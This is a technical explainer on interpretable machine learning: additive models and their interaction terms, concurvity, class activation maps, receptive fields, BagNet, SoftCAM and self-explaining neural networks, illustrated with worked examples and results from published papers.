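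The weights affect the result and should reflect how common each combination is. If the two features are independent and each is present in 10% of people instead of 50%, having the first feature raises the purified single effect by only 0.1 instead of 0.5, because the second feature is rarely there to complete the pair. A single effect in a model with pair terms therefore depends partly on the population.

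Purification changed the fitted terms considerably on real data. In a boosted-tree model of Californian house prices, the pair term for latitude and longitude put the most expensive property in the Pacific Ocean, and purification removed this error. In models fitted in two stages, the changes were smaller but didn't always vanish. For predicting deaths in intensive care, the curve for age barely changed, but the curve for blood urea nitrogen, a kidney marker involved in many pairs, changed noticeably and became more jagged because the pair terms had been hiding noise.

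Whether two features interact can depend on the scale of the output. They interact in the product $x_1x_2$, but its logarithm, $\log x_1 + \log x_2$, is a sum of one function per feature.

### Features that trade effects

If features depend on each other, an effect can move from one feature's curve to another's, even without pair terms. In *Curve Your Enthusiasm*, Siems, Ripken and colleagues (2023) draw $x_1$ from a normal distribution and set $x_2 = |x_1|$. Their correlation is zero because positive and negative values of $x_1$ cancel out, so the usual check for correlated features finds nothing. But the curve for $x_1$ can compute $|x_1|$, so if the target is $x_2$, then $x_2$, $|x_1|$ and $3|x_1| - 2x_2$ are all perfect models.

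Concurvity is the counterpart, for curves, of the correlated columns that make a linear model's weights unstable. It exists when some set of curves, not all zero, adds up to a constant at every data point. We can then add any multiple of that set to a fitted model and adjust $b$ without changing any prediction on those data.

Siems and colleagues also found it in NeuralProphet, a forecasting model that adds a daily and a weekly cycle, each made of waves. The seventh wave of the weekly cycle repeats once a day, so it is the same as the first wave of the daily cycle. By default, NeuralProphet uses only three weekly waves, which avoids the overlap but gave a poor fit in their example. With 400 waves for each cycle, the fit improved, but both cycles filled with rapid oscillations that cancelled each other.

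Their remedy is to add a penalty to the training loss, the average absolute correlation between the contributions of all pairs of features:

$$R_\perp = \frac{2}{p(p-1)} \sum_{i<j} \left|\operatorname{Corr}\big(f_i(x_i), f_j(x_j)\big)\right|$$

Here $p$ is the number of features. If all these correlations are zero, exact concurvity is impossible. In the example with $|x_1|$, the penalty reduced the correlation between the two contributions from 0.92 to −0.03 with little loss of accuracy.

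Separate curves are easier to read but not necessarily correct. When Siems and colleagues made $x_2$ an exact copy of the feature that determined the target, the penalised network put the effect into one of the two curves, and which one depended on the random starting weights. At a correlation of 0.9, it put the effect into the true feature's curve more often. If the target is $x_1 + x_2$ and the features are correlated, the correct contributions are correlated too, so the penalty discourages the correct model.

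Agarwal and colleagues' feature dropout instead spreads an effect over correlated features. The choice between concentrating an effect and spreading it resembles the choice between lasso and ridge for linear weights. In both cases the designer decides how to divide the effect, because the data don't determine it.

### Equally accurate models that disagree

Chang, Tan and colleagues (2020), in *How Interpretable and Trustworthy are GAMs?*, fitted GAMs with different algorithms to ten data sets. The four best algorithms, with average AUCs between 86.4% and 86.6%, were two kinds of boosted trees (one of them EBMs), splines, and FLAM, which penalises differences between neighbouring values and so tends to produce flat curves.

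Their curves often disagreed. On the reoffending data, the spline model showed a strong effect of race. A greedy variant of the EBM, which always picks the most useful feature next, showed almost none. The two AUCs were 74.3% and 74.5%, so an auditor looking for racial bias could reach opposite conclusions from models with nearly the same accuracy. FLAM and the spline model also disagreed about the length of stay, with a flat curve in one and a steep rise in the other.

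Chang and colleagues think that models that rely on few features can hide bias, because stronger features that correlate with race absorb the effect of race. They also argue that such models serve small groups worse. On census data about income, the greedy variant's loss was 5% higher than the normal EBM's overall, and 19% higher for the smallest racial group, which had 271 people. On the reoffending data, it was 6% higher for Asian defendants but 2% lower for Native Americans. These groups had only 31 and 11 people, so I wouldn't read much into either number.

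To find out which curves to trust, Chang and colleagues generated new outcomes from known curves and checked how well each algorithm recovered them. Most did best on curves of their own kind. Tree-based models captured sharp jumps that splines missed, but they also drew a jump at a blood pressure of 225 when the true curve was smooth. Each algorithm's lowest recovery score across all the generators, out of 100, was 54 for FLAM, 52 for the second kind of boosted trees, 38 for EBMs and 35 for splines. The researchers still recommend tree-based GAMs overall, because they also weigh accuracy, anomaly detection and the use of many features. But without other support, a jump in an EBM's curve is weak evidence that the real relationship jumps.

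Agarwal and colleagues draw one thin line for each network in their ensemble, which shows where the curves are uncertain. But all of the networks are trained the same way, so even where they agree, an additive model built from splines or trees might fit a different curve.

### Letting other features choose the curve

Xiong, Sinha and Zhang (2026), in *Neural Additive Experts*, loosen the additive constraint. Each feature gets several small networks, called experts, instead of one. A gate that sees all the features decides how to mix them:

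$$o_i(x) = \sum_{k=1}^{K} r_{ik}(x)\, g_{ik}(x_i)$$

Here $g_{ik}$ is the $k$-th expert for feature $i$, and the gate's weights $r_{ik}(x)$ are non-negative and sum to one. The prediction is a constant plus the contributions $o_i$.

In one of their simulations, the outcome is $x_1 - \tfrac12 + x_2\sin(4\pi x_1)$ plus noise, and $x_2$ is either 1 or −1. A NAM learns nearly a straight line for $x_1$, because the opposite waves for $x_2 = 1$ and $x_2 = -1$ average out. The new model can give $x_1$ one expert for each wave and select between them based on $x_2$.

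This is the same problem as with $(x_1+x_2)^2$. If the whole wave is credited to $x_1$, the contribution of $x_2$ is zero, although flipping $x_2$ can move the prediction by 2. An equally accurate model could credit the wave to $x_2$ and let $x_1$ control the gate. Xiong and colleagues' proof that their model can imitate pairwise terms assigns each product to one of its two features.

The damage is limited, though, because a contribution always lies between the lowest and highest expert outputs for that feature value, and a reader can plot this range. Penalizing differences between the experts narrows the range, and in the limit the model becomes an ordinary GAM. Xiong and colleagues also measure additivity as the share of a contribution's variance that the feature's own value explains. This share is 1 for a GAM and would be about 0.14 for $x_1$ in the simulation if its contribution included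 the whole wave.

The extra freedom reduces error on some data sets. On house prices, the model's RMSE was 0.451, against 0.572 for a NAM and 0.443 for boosted trees with interactions. On income and fraud, it only matched the best ordinary GAMs. When Xiong and colleagues report how complex the explanation is, they count one component per feature and leave out the gate.

Di Cecco starts from the opposite end, with an ordinary dense network. He takes two data points, swaps the value of one feature between them, and penalises the network if

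$$f(x) - f(x^{(i)}) - f(\tilde{x}^{(i)}) + f(\tilde{x})$$

differs from zero, where $x^{(i)}$ and $\tilde{x}^{(i)}$ are the two points after the swap. This is the four-point test for interactions, applied to one feature against all the others. On house prices, a mild penalty removed 91% of the measured interaction and raised the squared error only from 0.370 to about 0.378. The remaining interactions are small but can involve any features, so the curves of such a network are approximations.

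### Too many curves

A NAM with all pairwise terms needs 4,950 pair networks for 100 features and almost half a million for 1,000. In *Neural Additive and Basis Models with Feature Selection and Interactions*, Kishimoto, Yamanishi and colleagues (2026) could not run such a model on more than about a hundred features, even with 80 GB of GPU memory. They instead fix the number of curves and pair terms in advance and learn the inputs during training. Each network at first receives a weighted mixture of all the features. The weights gradually concentrate on a single feature, and the finished model keeps only that one.

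This made it possible to use 500 pair terms with thousands of features. But 500 heat maps are too many for anyone to study, and when several features carry the same information, the choice among them may be as arbitrary as with lasso.

Hung, Lin and Calhoun (2025), in *Sparse Deep Additive Model with Interactions*, reduce the number of pairs by first screening for features that have some visible effect on their own. Both features in the "both present" score above pass this screen, since each alone changes the average score by 0.5. The screen would miss the two coin flips in the target that is 1 when they differ, because neither flip alone changes the average. Hung and colleagues prove that the screen misses a feature only if its effect averages out completely, which they consider rare in real data.

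### What the plots leave to compute

Even correct curves for every feature don't immediately answer some practical questions. For example, a loan applicant may want to know which facts were enough to settle the decision, even if everything else had changed slightly. Bassan, Elboher and colleagues (2026), in *Provably Explaining Neural Additive Models*, look for the smallest such set of features.

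Suppose an applicant's total score is 1.4 and the bank approves any score of at least zero. Within the permitted range of variation, four features could lower the score by at most 0.3, 0.4, 0.6 and 1.2. The first three together can lower it by only 1.3, so fixing the fourth guarantees approval. A common general-purpose method goes through the features in some order and lets each one vary if approval is still guaranteed. If it starts with the fourth feature, it can't let any of the others vary, and it returns an explanation with three features instead of one, even though none of the three can be removed from it.

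Sorting an additive model's features by their largest possible drop leads directly to the shortest explanation. In a general network, the drops don't simply add up, and the search can require exponentially many checks, each of which is hard.

The remaining difficulty is finding the largest drop for each curve. People usually draw shape functions by evaluating the network at sampled points, and a narrow dip can fall between two samples. Bassan and colleagues instead use verification software, which can prove that a curve stays above a given level throughout an interval. They repeatedly halve the range of possible values for each curve's minimum until the order of the features is certain, then search that order. The number of checks this search needs grows only logarithmically with the number of features.

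## Sum-pooling over the regions of an image

An additive model needs features that mean something on their own, such as age or blood pressure. A single pixel doesn't, because the pixel at a given position may show a dog in one photograph and the sky in the next. Self-explainable image models therefore sum over regions, and a deep network computes the term for each region.

The usual network for images is a convolutional network. Its first layer slides small filters over the image. At each position, a filter multiplies the pixels in its window by its weights and adds the products, so each filter produces a grid of numbers, called a feature map. Each later layer applies its own filters to the stack of feature maps from the layer before. Some layers move their filters several steps at a time, which shrinks the grid. ResNet-50, a common network with 50 layers, turns a photograph of 224 × 224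 pixels into 2,048 feature maps with 7 × 7 locations each.

Older networks then joined all these numbers into one long list and passed it through several dense layers. Each unit in a dense layer receives every number from the layer before, so information from different locations is thoroughly mixed in the logits.

### Global average pooling

*Network In Network* (Lin, Chen and Yan, 2013) replaces the dense layers with global average pooling. The last convolutional layer produces one feature map per class, and the average of each map is the logit for that class, which goes into the softmax. Global average pooling gives every location the same weight, whereas attention-based pooling computes a separate weight for each.

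Dense layers have many weights and easily fit accidental patterns in the training data. Averaging has no weights, which was a large part of its appeal. This more transparent design was also slightly more accurate on CIFAR-10, a set of 60,000 small photographs in ten classes. The network of Lin and colleagues misclassified 10.41% of the test images with average pooling, 10.88% with a dense layer and dropout, and 11.59% with a dense layer alone.

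Each map also shows where on the grid the score for its class comes from. In Lin and colleagues' formula, the last layer replaces negative values with zero, so a location can raise the logit of a class but never lower it. Evidence against a class can therefore appear only as evidence for other classes.

### Class activation maps

In most later networks, the classes share feature maps. These networks average each map and pass the averages to a single linear classifier. *Learning Deep Features for Discriminative Localization* (Zhou, Khosla and colleagues, 2015) showed that the logit for each class is still a sum over locations.

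Let $A_k(r)$ be the value of feature map $k$ at location $r$, and let the grid have $R$ locations. If class $c$ gives map $k$ the weight $w_k^c$, its logit is

$$z_c = b_c + \sum_k w_k^c \left(\frac{1}{R}\sum_r A_k(r)\right) = b_c + \frac{1}{R}\sum_r \underbrace{\sum_k w_k^c A_k(r)}_{M_c(r)}$$

The second step only changes the order of the two sums, so the right side applies the classifier at every location and then averages, whereas the left side averages first. The grid $M_c$ is the evidence map of class $c$, which Zhou and colleagues call a class activation map. Location $r$ contributes $M_c(r)/R$ to the logit.

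Take a network with two feature maps on a 2 × 2 grid, one that responds to fur and one that responds to wheels:

$$A_{\text{fur}} = \begin{pmatrix} 4 & 0 \\ 2 & 2 \end{pmatrix}, \qquad A_{\text{wheel}} = \begin{pmatrix} 0 & 6 \\ 0 & 2 \end{pmatrix}$$

Both averages are 2. If "dog" has a weight of 3 for fur, −1 for wheels and no constant, its logit is $3 \cdot 2 - 1 \cdot 2 = 4$. Applying the same weights at every location gives

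$$M_{\text{dog}} = \begin{pmatrix} 12 & -6 \\ 6 & 4 \end{pmatrix}$$

and the average of these four numbers is again 4. The upper left location contributes 3 points and the upper right one −1.5.

To explain why the network chose one class over another, it helps to subtract their maps, because adding the same amount to every logit leaves the softmax probabilities unchanged. With weights of −1 and 2, "car" gets a logit of 2 and the map

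$$M_{\text{car}} = \begin{pmatrix} -4 & 12 \\ -2 & 2 \end{pmatrix}$$

The lower right location has a value of 4 for dog and 2 for car. It hardly helps to decide between the two classes, although it looks like good evidence for a dog when the dog map is viewed alone.

Averaging and the classifier can be swapped because both are linear. The swap fails if a unit between them computes, for example, $\max(0, \text{fur} - \text{wheel})$. Pooling first gives $\max(0, 2-2) = 0$, while applying the unit at each location gives 4, 0, 2 and 0, which average 1.5. Pooling first also makes the locations interact. Deleting the fur at the upper left leaves the output at 0. But removing the wheel at the upper right first raises the output to 1.5, and deleting the fur then lowers it to 0.5, so the upper left location has no fixed share of the output.

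To get maps from well-known networks, Zhou and colleagues replaced the last layers with a new convolutional layer, average pooling and a linear classifier. They then retrained the networks on ImageNet, which has 1.3 million training photographs in 1,000 classes. The top-5 error, the share of images whose correct class is not among the five highest scores, rose from 11.4% to 12.2% for VGG. For AlexNet, an older network, it rose from 19.5% to 26.3%, and adding two convolutional layers reduced it to 20.9%. GoogLeNet had no stack of dense layers to remove, but Zhou and colleagues removed some of its convolutional layers to get a finer map, with a grid of 14 × 14 instead of 7 × 7. Its error rose from 11.3% to 13.2%, mainly because of this change.

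They tested the maps by using them to locate objects. In each map, they kept the area above 20% of the maximum and drew a box around the largest connected piece. An answer counted as correct only if both the class and the box were right. The top-5 error was 43.0% for the modified GoogLeNet and 49.3% for the original, which has a coarser grid. On the separate test set, with some hand-tuned rules for choosing boxes, the modified network's error was 37.1%. Networks trained on boxes had lower errors, 34.2% for AlexNet and 26.7% for GoogLeNet.

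This is impressive for a network trained without bounding boxes, but an accurate box and a faithful explanation are different things. For the briard, a breed of dog, the map highlights mainly the head. A box based on this map would fit the dog poorly, but the map may still correctly show what the network used.

Taking the maximum of each feature map instead of the average hardly affected classification (13.9% top-5 error against 13.2%), but it raised the localisation error to 45.3%. Only the strongest location in each map affects the maximum, so training doesn't reward a response to the rest of the object.

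### Heat maps for networks with dense layers

Grad-CAM, a popular post-hoc method, extends class activation maps to networks that keep their dense layers. It computes how sensitive the logit is to each value in a feature map, then uses the average of these sensitivities as the map's weight. In a network that ends in average pooling and a linear classifier, the sensitivity is the same at every location, so Grad-CAM reproduces the class activation map, except that it changes the scale and removes negative values. With dense layers, the sensitivity can vary by location, so a single weight per map can be badly wrong.

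Taimeskhanov, Sicre and Garreau (2024), in *CAM-Based Methods Can See through Walls*, built a network that exposes the error. In a variant of VGG-16, they fixed at zero all the weights that connect the lower 9 of the grid's 14 rows to the first dense layer, so the bottom 54 rows of pixels, 24% of the image, cannot affect the prediction. The network still reached a top-5 accuracy of 87.0% on ImageNet, compared with 90.4% without the restriction. They then made 200 test images that each show two animals of the same kind, one of them in those bottom rows.

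The score is the size of the heat map inside the strip divided by the size of the whole map, where size is the square root of the sum of the squared values. A correct map scores zero, and a uniformly bright map would score 0.49. Grad-CAM scored about 0.22, and EigenCAM, the worst of the related methods, scored above 0.5.

Only HiResCAM scored zero. It multiplies each value by the logit's sensitivity to it, so it assigns zero to the disconnected rows. But its maps were blank over the lower 61% of the image, when only the lowest 24% has no influence on the logit. The pixels in between affect the logit through the upper rows of the grid, because each grid location depends on a much larger area of the image than the cell it occupies.

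### What a grid location depends on

The receptive field of a location is the part of the image that can influence its value. Araujo, Norris and Sim (2019), in *Computing Receptive Fields of Convolutional Neural Networks*, derive its width for a network with $L$ layers:

$$r = 1 + \sum_{l=1}^{L} (k_l - 1) \prod_{i=1}^{l-1} s_i$$

Here $k_l$ is the width of the filters in layer $l$, and $s_i$ is how many steps layer $i$ moves its filters at a time. Three layers with filters of width 3 that move one step at a time have a receptive field of $1 + 2 + 2 + 2 = 7$ pixels. If the first layer moves two steps at a time, the field grows to $1 + 2 + 4 + 4 = 11$ pixels.

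In deep networks these terms quickly add up to a large receptive field. Araujo and colleagues list 212 pixels for VGG-16, 483 for ResNet-50 and 1,507 for ResNet-152, while the photographs are usually 224 pixels wide. In ResNet-50, even a corner location has a field that covers the whole photograph.

The evidence map is still exact on the grid, since $M_c(r)/R$ is what location $r$ adds to the logit. But each of the 49 terms can depend on every pixel. In the general form, every group $G_i$ is then the entire image, so the model doesn't meet the condition that each term may depend on only a few inputs. A network could, in principle, compute its evidence about the lower right corner at the upper left location. Laying the map over the photograph would then show that evidence in the wrong corner, even though the map is arithmetically correct.

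In practice, most of the influence comes from the middle of the full receptive field. *Understanding the Effective Receptive Field in Deep Convolutional Neural Networks* (Luo, Li and colleagues, 2017) explains this by the number of paths from a pixel to a location. With two layers of 3-wide filters, the five pixels of a row have 1, 2, 3, 2 and 1 paths. With more layers, this profile approaches a bell curve. The curve's width grows only with the square root of the number of layers, while the full field's width grows linearly. For twenty such layers with equal weights, the field is 41 pixels wide but the curve's standard deviation is only 3.7 pixels, so about 95% of the influence along a row comes from the middle 15 pixels.

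This helps to explain why class activation maps usually highlight the right object, but it doesn't guarantee that they do. Luo and colleagues derived the bell curve for simplified networks with equal or random weights, and they observed that the effective field grows during training, as it also does when layers shrink the grid. An influence that is small on average can still decide the outcome for a particular image.

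### BagNet

Brendel and Bethge (2019), in *Approximating CNNs with Bag-of-Local-Features Models Works Surprisingly Well on ImageNet*, shrank the receptive field of a ResNet-50 by replacing most of its 3 × 3 filters with 1 × 1 filters. A 1 × 1 filter combines the feature maps at a single location, so $k_l - 1$ is zero and the layer adds nothing to the receptive field. The resulting network, BagNet, has three versions, with receptive fields of 9, 17 and 33 pixels.

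BagNet turns each patch of that size into 2,048 features, and a linear classifier turns those features into one score per class. The average of a class's scores over all patches is its logit. The largest patch covers only 2% of a 224 × 224 photograph, and nothing outside a patch can affect its scores. Neighbouring patches overlap, so a single pixel affects the scores of several patches and the model doesn't give it a separate contribution. The patches are fixed in advance, which makes BagNet a useful baseline for models that learn their feature groups.

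BagNet is named after bag-of-features models, the leading image classifiers before deep learning, which reached up to 75% top-5 accuracy on ImageNet. These models counted typical local patterns in an image, as one might count the words in a document, and ignored where the patterns were. BagNet also ignores their arrangement. Brendel and Bethge note that five loose wheels would give it more evidence for a bicycle than an ordinary photograph of a bicycle would.

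With patches of 17 pixels, BagNet reached a top-5 accuracy of 80.5%, the same as AlexNet. With 33 pixels, it reached 87.6%. Brendel and Bethge measured 90.1% for VGG-16. ResNet-50, the network that BagNet modifies, is more accurate than VGG-16, so limiting it to 33-pixel patches lowers its accuracy by more than 2.5 points. BagNets are also slower. They process about 155 images a second, against 570 for ResNet-50, because they shrink the grid less and so have more locations to compute.

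Since the patches don't interact, the effects of distant changes must add up exactly. Suppose covering a dog's eye lowers BagNet's logit by 2 and covering a paw lowers it by 3. If the covered areas are more than one patch width apart, covering both lowers the logit by 5. Brendel and Bethge tested whether effects also add up in ordinary networks. They divided each photograph into squares and replaced every second square in every second row with its average colour, first one square at a time and then all together. They correlated the sum of the separate drops with the joint drop.

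VGG-16 showed few interactions between parts more than 30 pixels apart, and deeper networks showed more. Correlation is a lenient measure here, because it would be perfect even if the joint drop were always half the sum of the separate drops. A second experiment also suggested that VGG-16 depends little on interactions between distant parts. Brendel and Bethge scrambled the photographs in a way that kept local textures but destroyed overall shapes. VGG-16 still reached a top-5 accuracy of 79.4%, although people find the scrambled pictures hard to recognise.

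The patches of the validation images with the highest score for each class indicate what BagNet had learned. For the tench, a large fish, many of these patches showed fingers in front of a greenish background. People tend to hold a tench up like a trophy for photographs, so fingers predict the label well. A patch that contains only fingers gets its score from the fingers alone. A bright spot over the fingers on a ResNet-50's class activation map would not show that the fingers alone produced the score, because its value could depend on the fish next to them.

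The patches also explained some errors. BagNet identifies book jackets mainly by text, so it confuses them with printed T-shirts and websites. In one photograph of a cleaver, pieces of green cucumber had edges like those of an apple, and both BagNet and VGG-16 labelled the image "Granny Smith".

However, the highest-scoring patches are extreme cases, so a gallery of them can mislead, just as a chart of the ten largest contributions can in a linear model with hundreds of features. Brendel and Bethge replaced every patch score with 1 if it exceeded a threshold and 0 otherwise, and for some thresholds the top-5 accuracy stayed within 3 to 4% of the original. The decision therefore seems to depend mostly on how many patches favour a class, and much less on how strongly any one patch does.

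The maps also predicted which regions matter to other networks. Masking the 100 small squares where the 33-pixel version of BagNet found the most evidence lowered ResNet-50's average probability for its leading class to 0.29. Masking squares chosen by four post-hoc methods, all with full access to ResNet-50, lowered it only to between 0.38 and 0.55. On VGG-16, one of the four methods, DeepLIFT, did better than this version of BagNet, lowering the probability to 0.16 compared with 0.19. The ranking in this deletion test might change with another way of masking, but the result suggests that ResNet-50 relies on many of the same local features as BagNet.

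### Sparse evidence maps for medical images

Small patches suit retinal images because the lesions are often tiny and scattered. In 2023, Djoumessi and colleagues trained a BagNet to grade retinal disease and added a lasso penalty on the evidence map. *Soft-CAM* (Djoumessi and Berens, 2025) applies this idea to standard networks.

SoftCAM removes the pooling and the dense layers at the end of a network. In their place, it puts a 1 × 1 convolution that produces one evidence map per class, and it averages each map to get the logit. Training can penalise the map values $M_c(r)$ directly:

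$$\lambda_1 \sum_{c,r} |M_c(r)| + \lambda_2 \sum_{c,r} M_c(r)^2$$

The first term is the lasso penalty and the second is the ridge penalty. In the 2 × 2 example, the map values must add up to 16 to give a logit of 4. The values 12, −6, 6 and 4 do so with a lasso penalty of 28 (with $\lambda_1 = 1$). The penalty would be only 16 if none of the four values were negative, so lasso discourages evidence that cancels out. As with identical columns in a linear model, the lasso penalty is the same for one large value as for an even spread, while the ridge penalty is lower for the even spread.

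Djoumessi and Berens tested SoftCAM on detecting diabetic eye disease in photographs of the back of the eye, deposits called drusen in OCT scans (cross-sections of the retina), and pneumonia in chest X-rays. The table gives the accuracies.

| Model | Eye photographs | OCT scans | Chest X-rays |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 89.9% | 99.4% | 95.3% |
| ResNet-50 with SoftCAM | 89.9% | 99.4% | 94.2% |
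| ResNet-50 with SoftCAM and lasso | 89.5% | 99.6% | 94.1% |
| VGG-16 | 90.7% | 99.4% | 95.2% |
| VGG-16 with SoftCAM | 91.5% | 99.4% | 95.7% |
| VGG-16 with SoftCAM and lasso | 91.1% | 98.8% | 95.3% |

The first two rows should show equal accuracy, so comparing them is not really a test. A 1 × 1 convolution is a linear classifier applied at every location, and by the exchange argument, averaging before or after it gives the same result. An unpenalised SoftCAM version of ResNet-50 therefore computes the same function as the ordinary network. The difference of 1.1 points on chest X-rays presumably comes from the training runs, so it gives a rough idea of how much the accuracies vary by chance.

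VGG-16 is a real test because it has several dense layers with nonlinear steps between them. SoftCAM turns these into 1 × 1 convolutions, which process each location separately with the same weights, so the model computes a different function. Its accuracy didn't fall on any of the three data sets. The lasso penalty also restricts the model, and it lowered accuracy by at most 0.6 points. That loss occurred on the OCT scans, where it amounts to three of the 500 test images. All these differences are smaller than the one between the two equivalent ResNets. Accuracy might still fall measurably on harder tasks, although Djoumessi and Berens also report accuracies close to those of the ordinary networks with five grades of eye disease (about 85%) and four classes of OCT scan (about 97%).

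Djoumessi and Berens then checked whether the maps highlight lesions. They divided each image into 33-pixel squares and counted how many of the 15 squares with the highest values overlapped a marked area. Clinicians had marked the lesions in 65 eye photographs and 40 OCT scans, and the X-rays came with boxes around the affected areas. Guided backpropagation, one of the post-hoc methods in the comparison, traces positive influences back to individual pixels.

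| Share of the top 15 squares that overlap a marked area | ResNet-50: eye / OCT / chest | VGG-16: eye / OCT / chest |
|---|---|---|
| Grad-CAM | 0.37 / 0.15 / 0.75 | 0.65 / 0.15 / 0.72 |
| Guided backpropagation | 0.38 / 0.36 / 0.60 | 0.48 / 0.36 / 0.66 |
| SoftCAM | 0.40 / 0.46 / 0.74 | 0.54 / 0.72 / 0.74 |
| SoftCAM with lasso | 0.52 / 0.86 / 0.78 | 0.65 / 0.82 / 0.71 |

The lasso penalty improved the overlap in five of the six cases, most of all on the OCT scans. The advantage of unpenalised SoftCAM over Grad-CAM is harder to interpret. On ResNet-50, both apply the classifier's weights to the last feature maps, so they should produce nearly the same map, but on the OCT scans SoftCAM scored 0.46 and Grad-CAM 0.15. The gap might come from differences between the two trained networks or from the way the software computed Grad-CAM, but the design of SoftCAM can't account for it.

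Pneumonia often affects a large area of the lung, which a few sharp spots don't cover. On the X-rays, the lasso version placed the largest share of its evidence inside the boxes, while a ridge version covered more of the boxes' area than any other. Their accuracy was similar, at about 95%.

SoftCAM had mixed results in the deletion test. On the OCT scans with ResNet-50, SoftCAM with lasso had an area under the curve of 0.57, against at least 0.80 for the post-hoc methods (lower is better). On the eye photographs, also with ResNet-50, guided backpropagation did better, with 0.69 against 0.78 for SoftCAM with lasso and 0.79 without. Djoumessi and Berens suggest that the networks may use signals that clinicians don't notice. Wide receptive fields are another possible reason. Covering a square of the image does not delete the corresponding term, because that term also depends on pixels elsewhere,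 and the square affects other terms too.

Djoumessi and Berens acknowledge that the receptive fields are large and the maps coarse, with only 16 × 16 locations for an image of 512 × 512 pixels. According to figures from Araujo and colleagues, the field of one location can cover 89% of such an image in ResNet-50 and 17% in VGG-16. Neither penalty changes the size of these fields. Because SoftCAM keeps the standard network, it lacks the limit that a sparse BagNet places on what each term can depend on.

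### Classifier weights as prototypes

Boubekki and Clemmensen (2026), in *Post-hoc Self-Explanation of CNNs*, turn the exchange argument into a theorem. They treat the weights of each class as a prototype, a vector representing a typical example. The network multiplies the features at every location by this vector and averages the results, so any convolutional network that ends in average pooling and a linear classifier, such as an unmodified ResNet-50, already counts as self-explainable. The theorem applies to locations on the grid but does not narrow their receptive fields.

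The weights are also poor prototypes. Boubekki and Clemmensen compared them with the features of images from the same class, using cosine similarity, which is 1 for vectors that point in the same direction and 0 for vectors at right angles. The average was about 0.5 on each of three data sets. Weights that separate the classes well need not resemble the data, as with the linear models of brain recordings.

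A better prototype comes from k-means, an algorithm that groups vectors into clusters and represents each cluster by its average. These averages had similarities between 0.79 and 0.93, and using them in place of the classifier hardly changed the accuracy. On CUB-200, a set of bird photographs, the accuracy of a ResNet-34 fell from 79.1% to 78.6%.

This version compares the prototypes with the pooled features, so it doesn't show where in the image the evidence is. Another version assigns each grid location to its nearest prototype and predicts the class with the most locations. This is sum-pooling over votes of 0 or 1, much like BagNet with its thresholded patch scores. It reached 75.2% accuracy on the birds. To get more detailed maps, Boubekki and Clemmensen added features from two earlier blocks of the network, where the grid is finer and the receptive fields smaller, but accuracy fell to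 52.8%.

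## Linear models whose coefficients are computed by a network

The classifier at the end of a sum-pooling network applies the same weights to every image. Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola let a second network, the coefficient network, compute new weights for each input:

$$f(x) = \theta_1(x)\,x_1 + \dots + \theta_n(x)\,x_n = \theta(x)^\top x$$

A model of this kind might multiply age by 0.02 for a non-smoker and by 0.1 for a smoker. Each patient gets a separate linear model, with one contribution per feature. However, this formula does not explain the prediction without a further constraint.

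### Any function fits the formula

Take any function $f$ and any input other than zero, and set

$$\theta(x) = \frac{f(x)}{\|x\|^2}\,x$$

where $\|x\|^2$ is the sum of the squared features. Then $\theta(x)^\top x = f(x)\,\|x\|^2/\|x\|^2 = f(x)$, so every black box has an exact linear form.

At the point $(2, 3)$, the sum of squares is 13, so the first feature gets 4/13 of the score and the second gets 9/13, whatever the function $f$ is. For $3x_1 + x_2^2$, this gives contributions of 4.6 and 10.4 instead of 6 and 9. Even if $f$ ignores the second feature, that feature gets 69% of the score.

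A coefficient is more informative if, like an ordinary linear weight, it also shows how the score changes when the feature changes slightly. Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola want this to hold approximately around each input, while letting the coefficients differ between distant inputs.

### Self-explaining neural networks

A self-explaining neural network (SENN) has three parts. A concept encoder turns the input into a few numbers $h_1(x), \dots, h_k(x)$, called concepts. A coefficient network computes a coefficient $\theta_i(x)$ for each concept and each class. An aggregation function $g$ combines the products $\theta_i(x)\,h_i(x)$, usually by adding them. The concepts can be the input features themselves when the data is tabular, but the encoder learns them for images.

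The definition sets five conditions:

1. The aggregation function is monotone and additively separable, so the products don't interact.
2. The output never falls when one of the products rises.
3. The coefficients are stable. Around every input $x_0$, there is a neighbourhood and a constant $L$ such that $\|\theta(x) - \theta(x_0)\| \le L\,\|h(x) - h(x_0)\|$.
4. Each concept is an interpretable representation of the input.
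5. The number of concepts is small.

A plain sum meets both conditions on the aggregation function. The designer chooses the number and kind of concepts, so only stability needs a special training penalty.

If the coefficients were constants, the gradient of $f$ (its slopes with respect to the input features) would equal $\theta^\top J_h$, where the matrix $J_h$ holds the slopes of the concepts. The penalty measures how far the model is from this case:

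$$\mathcal{L}_\theta = \left\| \nabla_x f(x) - \theta(x)^\top J_h(x) \right\|$$

By the product rule, the difference inside the bars is $\sum_i h_i(x)\,\nabla\theta_i(x)$, the part of the slope that comes from changes in the coefficients.

For $(x_1+x_2)^2$ at the point $(2,3)$, splitting the output of 25 into contributions of 10 and 15 gives coefficients of 5 and 5. The slopes are 10 and 10, so the penalty is the length of the difference, $\|(5,5)\|$, or about 7.1. No coefficients whose contributions add up to 25 bring the penalty below 6.9, so training can hardly lower it without changing the function itself.

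However, the penalty doesn't reliably separate functions with interactions from those without. The function $3x_1 + x_2^2$ has no interaction, but with coefficients 3 and $x_2$ its penalty at the same point is 3, because the second coefficient changes. The function $\sqrt{x_1^2 + x_2^2}$ has an interaction, but its penalty can be zero. At $(3,4)$, the coefficients 0.6 and 0.8 equal the slopes and give contributions of 1.8 and 3.2. If $x_2$ drops to zero, the contribution of $x_1$ rises to 3, although $x_1$ hasn't changed. The penalty is still zero because, for tiny changes in the input, the changes in the two coefficients cancel out in the sum.

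The full training loss is

$$E_{\text{class}} + \lambda\,\mathcal{L}_\theta + \xi\,E_{\text{rec}}$$

The first term is the classification error, and $\lambda$ sets the strength of the stability penalty. The last term, weighted by $\xi$, is the error of a decoder that reconstructs the input from the concepts alone, which keeps the encoder from discarding too much information. Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola also encourage sparse concepts, so that only a few are active for each input, and illustrate each concept with the examples that have its highest values.

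### Accuracy and stability of SENN

On MNIST, a set of handwritten digits, SENN classified 99.11% of the test images correctly without the stability penalty and 98.7% with the strongest penalty tested, which means almost 50% more errors. On the COMPAS data, SENN's accuracy was 82.02%, compared with 78.54% for logistic regression. The labels in this experiment were the risk scores of a commercial algorithm, and Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola removed people whose label differed from that of most people with identical features. The result therefore doesn't measure how well SENN would predict actual reoffending.

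On CIFAR-10, SENN reached 78.56% accuracy, which Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola consider normal for a network of its size. But Lin and colleagues had reached almost 90% five years earlier with average pooling, so the experiment doesn't show that SENN can match strong image classifiers.

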